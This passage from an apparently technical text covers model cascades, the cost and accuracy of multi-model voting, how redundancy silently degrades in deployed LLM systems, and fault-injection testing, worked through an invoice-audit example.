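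Token counts and monetary cost do not always predict running time. When a model runs on a private computer, the processor often spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Several attempts can share each reading, so eight attempts take much less than eight times as long as one. Galanti and colleagues used tests to select a result from eight attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters, then compared it with one attempt by a related model with 32 billion. The smaller model matched the larger one on one programming benchmark and beat it on three. It was also 1.3 to 5.9 times faster and used less energy.

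This advantage shrinks on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the spare capacity. Commercial providers also usually charge for every token, whether the attempts run in parallel or one after another.

### Calling further routes only in doubt

A *cascade* starts with one or two routes and calls others only if the first results look unreliable. In the invoice audit, the system could run A and B and call C only when they disagree. If they agree, C cannot change the majority, so the cascade returns the same answers as the full vote. A and B disagree on 100 invoices, not counting any that both get wrong in different ways, so the system needs about 2.1 runs per invoice instead of three. The break-even threshold falls from 133 runs to about 73. However, the invoices that need C take longer, because C starts only after A and B have finished.

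Liu tested a similar cascade with the panel of four models described above. Two answered every question, and the other two answered only if the first pair disagreed. The cascade was as accurate as the full panel and averaged 2.07 calls per question on grade-school mathematics, 2.22 on competition mathematics and 3.40 on graduate science. It saves few calls on difficult questions, where the first two models often disagree.

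A cascade can also start with a single cheap route and use its confidence to decide whether to continue. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026) describes such a system in production, which judges whether search advertisements are relevant:

| System | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One language model with 8 billion parameters | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| All three models on every item | 89.3% | 1.28 |
| Cascade with uncorrected confidence scores | 88.2% | 0.50 |
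| Cascade with corrected confidence scores | 89.1% | 0.50 |

A small model settled 74.5% of the items alone. A correction adjusted its confidence scores to match how often it was right. Without this correction, the cascade was less accurate than the single language model.

A cascade saves less the more often its cheap route fails. If the cheap route costs a tenth as much as the expensive one and 20% of tasks need both, the average cost per task is 0.3 of an expensive run. The average rises to 1.05 if 95% of tasks need both, so starting with the expensive route would cost less.

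Shared failures also limit cascades. If a confidence score is low mainly because a question is hard for every model, escalating will add cost and produce another wrong answer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that adding stages helped less here, even when the score was just as good at separating the current model's right and wrong answers. The builder should therefore measure how often the next route is right only on the cases passed to it.

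A cascade that works well on one kind of error may do worse on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades of inexpensive models that look for false or unsupported statements. On three types of error, the cascades beat the much larger GPT-6 Sol by 0.6 to 2.6 points at no more than 3.3% of its estimated cost. On two other types, they scored 3.9 and 7.1 points lower than GPT-6 Sol. The best settings differed by type, and the results use whichever setting scored highest, so they may somewhat overstate how well the cascades perform.

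Some groups of models are affordable without a cascade. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that groups of small models scored at least 95.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.4 alone, and that the groups could cost less. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count, so the result may not carry over to tasks without such checks.

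### How redundancy disappears in service

A deployed system can lose its redundancy while its output still looks normal. Suppose route C stops working after an update, and the software uses A's answer whenever A and B disagree. The system is now only as accurate as A alone, so its error rate rises from 8.5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the company would need to check nearly 6,000 invoices from before the update and as many from after it.

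C's own success rate falls from 85% to zero, which is obvious after a few invoices if someone is recording each route's results. The system should log every route's crashes, missed deadlines and valid results separately, and raise an alarm when the number of working routes falls. This is especially important for software like vLLM's router, which can return a normal response after part of its process has failed. The operator should repair or replace the lost route, and in the meantime the system may need a stricter rule for refusing to answer.

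A route can also keep returning results that have become wrong. To detect this without knowing the right answers, the operator can track how often each route disagrees with the selected result. In the audit, C disagrees on about 10.5% of invoices. If that rises to 30% after a change in the tax rules, something is wrong. But C might be the only route with the new rules, so the operator examines a sample of disagreements before switching any route off.

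**Routes can become more alike** even as each one improves. Suppose an update to B reduces its failures from 120 to 100, but B now shares 85 of them with A. B and C share 50, A and C still share 50, and all three fail on 45. The vote now fails on 95 invoices instead of 85, even though B has improved. The correlation φ between A's and B's failures has risen from 0.49 to 0.83.

Liu's measurements give a rough scale for error correlation in language models. The average was 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. If the correlation between two separate models approaches that of repeated answers, the second model has lost much of its value as an alternative.

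Training routes on one another's outputs may have this effect. Liu trained a small model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched the consensus of three other models. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, nearly as much as the 5.5 points from training on known correct answers. The experiment measured accuracy, but not whether the model had also picked up the others' mistakes. A builder who uses this method should leave at least one route out of the training.

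After every model update, the operator should rerun the audit and compare the shared failures with those from the previous run. Nogueira and colleagues intend their method to be used this way. Updating one route at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a change. If two routes have grown too similar, the operator can restore an older version of one or replace it with a different method.

A selector can overfit its own test set, so that some of its apparent advantage is luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which was better than the alternative. Choosing a design and testing it on the same cases wrongly certified an improvement 24.6% of the time. Testing the chosen design on separate cases and counting the computation used in the search reduced this to 2.0%.

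The effect is smaller when there is little to tune. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades with inexpensive fallback models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when their thresholds were chosen on the test cases, and by at most 2.5 points when the thresholds were chosen on other data.

To detect this problem, the builder can measure the selector's error rate on recent cases that nobody used for tuning. If the rate is clearly higher than on the original test set, the builder should retune the selector on newer data and test it on a third set. An old test set also becomes less useful each time someone changes the system in response to its results.

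### Disabling a route on purpose

Recorded results can show how losing a route would affect accuracy. Liu removed each of four models in turn from a panel answering 30 competition problems. Removing either Claude or Kimi lowered the number of right answers from 21 to 15, while removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 23. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it shows that including a route can lower accuracy.

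Such a calculation does not show whether the working system would detect the loss. Engineers test this with *fault injection*, causing a failure on purpose and observing the response. Fault injection on live systems is called chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that the rest of the system can replace them.

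Researchers have adapted the method to language models. In *MA-Mesh* (2026), the experimenters stop an agent, corrupt its instructions or corrupt its input and output, either separately or together. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes a tool called AgentChaos that alters a model's responses before the rest of the system receives them. For the three invoice routes, a basic set of tests might look like this:

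| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| C stops | The system continues with A and B and reports the loss |
| C never finishes | The system stops waiting at the deadline and records a failure |
| C returns text instead of a number | The selector discards the result and does not count it as a vote |
| C returns plausible but wrong totals | A and B outvote C, and an alarm reports the rise in disagreements |
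| A and C return the same wrong total | A separate check rejects the total |
| The selector accepts every result | A regular test with a known wrong result raises an alarm |

A corrupted route can do more harm than a missing one. If C always returns a wrong total, A and B must both be right for the vote to succeed, so the system fails on 160 of the 1,000 invoices. If C is missing and the system uses A whenever A and B disagree, it fails on 100.

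*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists two agents agreeing on a wrong answer among the faults to inject, and says a majority vote or an independent critic should catch it. With only three routes, a vote cannot catch this fault because the two wrong routes are the majority.

A tester needs records of the same task with and without a fault to see how far the fault spreads. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb messages between agents, calls to models and calls to other software. It aligns the records of normal and disturbed runs, but users have to compare them themselves. A language model's output varies between runs even without a fault, so one pair of runs is not enough to attribute a difference to the injected fault.

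The first tests should run on a copy of the system that cannot send invoices or make payments. Later tests can use a small share of live tasks if someone can stop the test immediately and the remaining routes are reliable enough on their own. Repeating the tests after every major update also checks the alarms, which may otherwise go unused for months.
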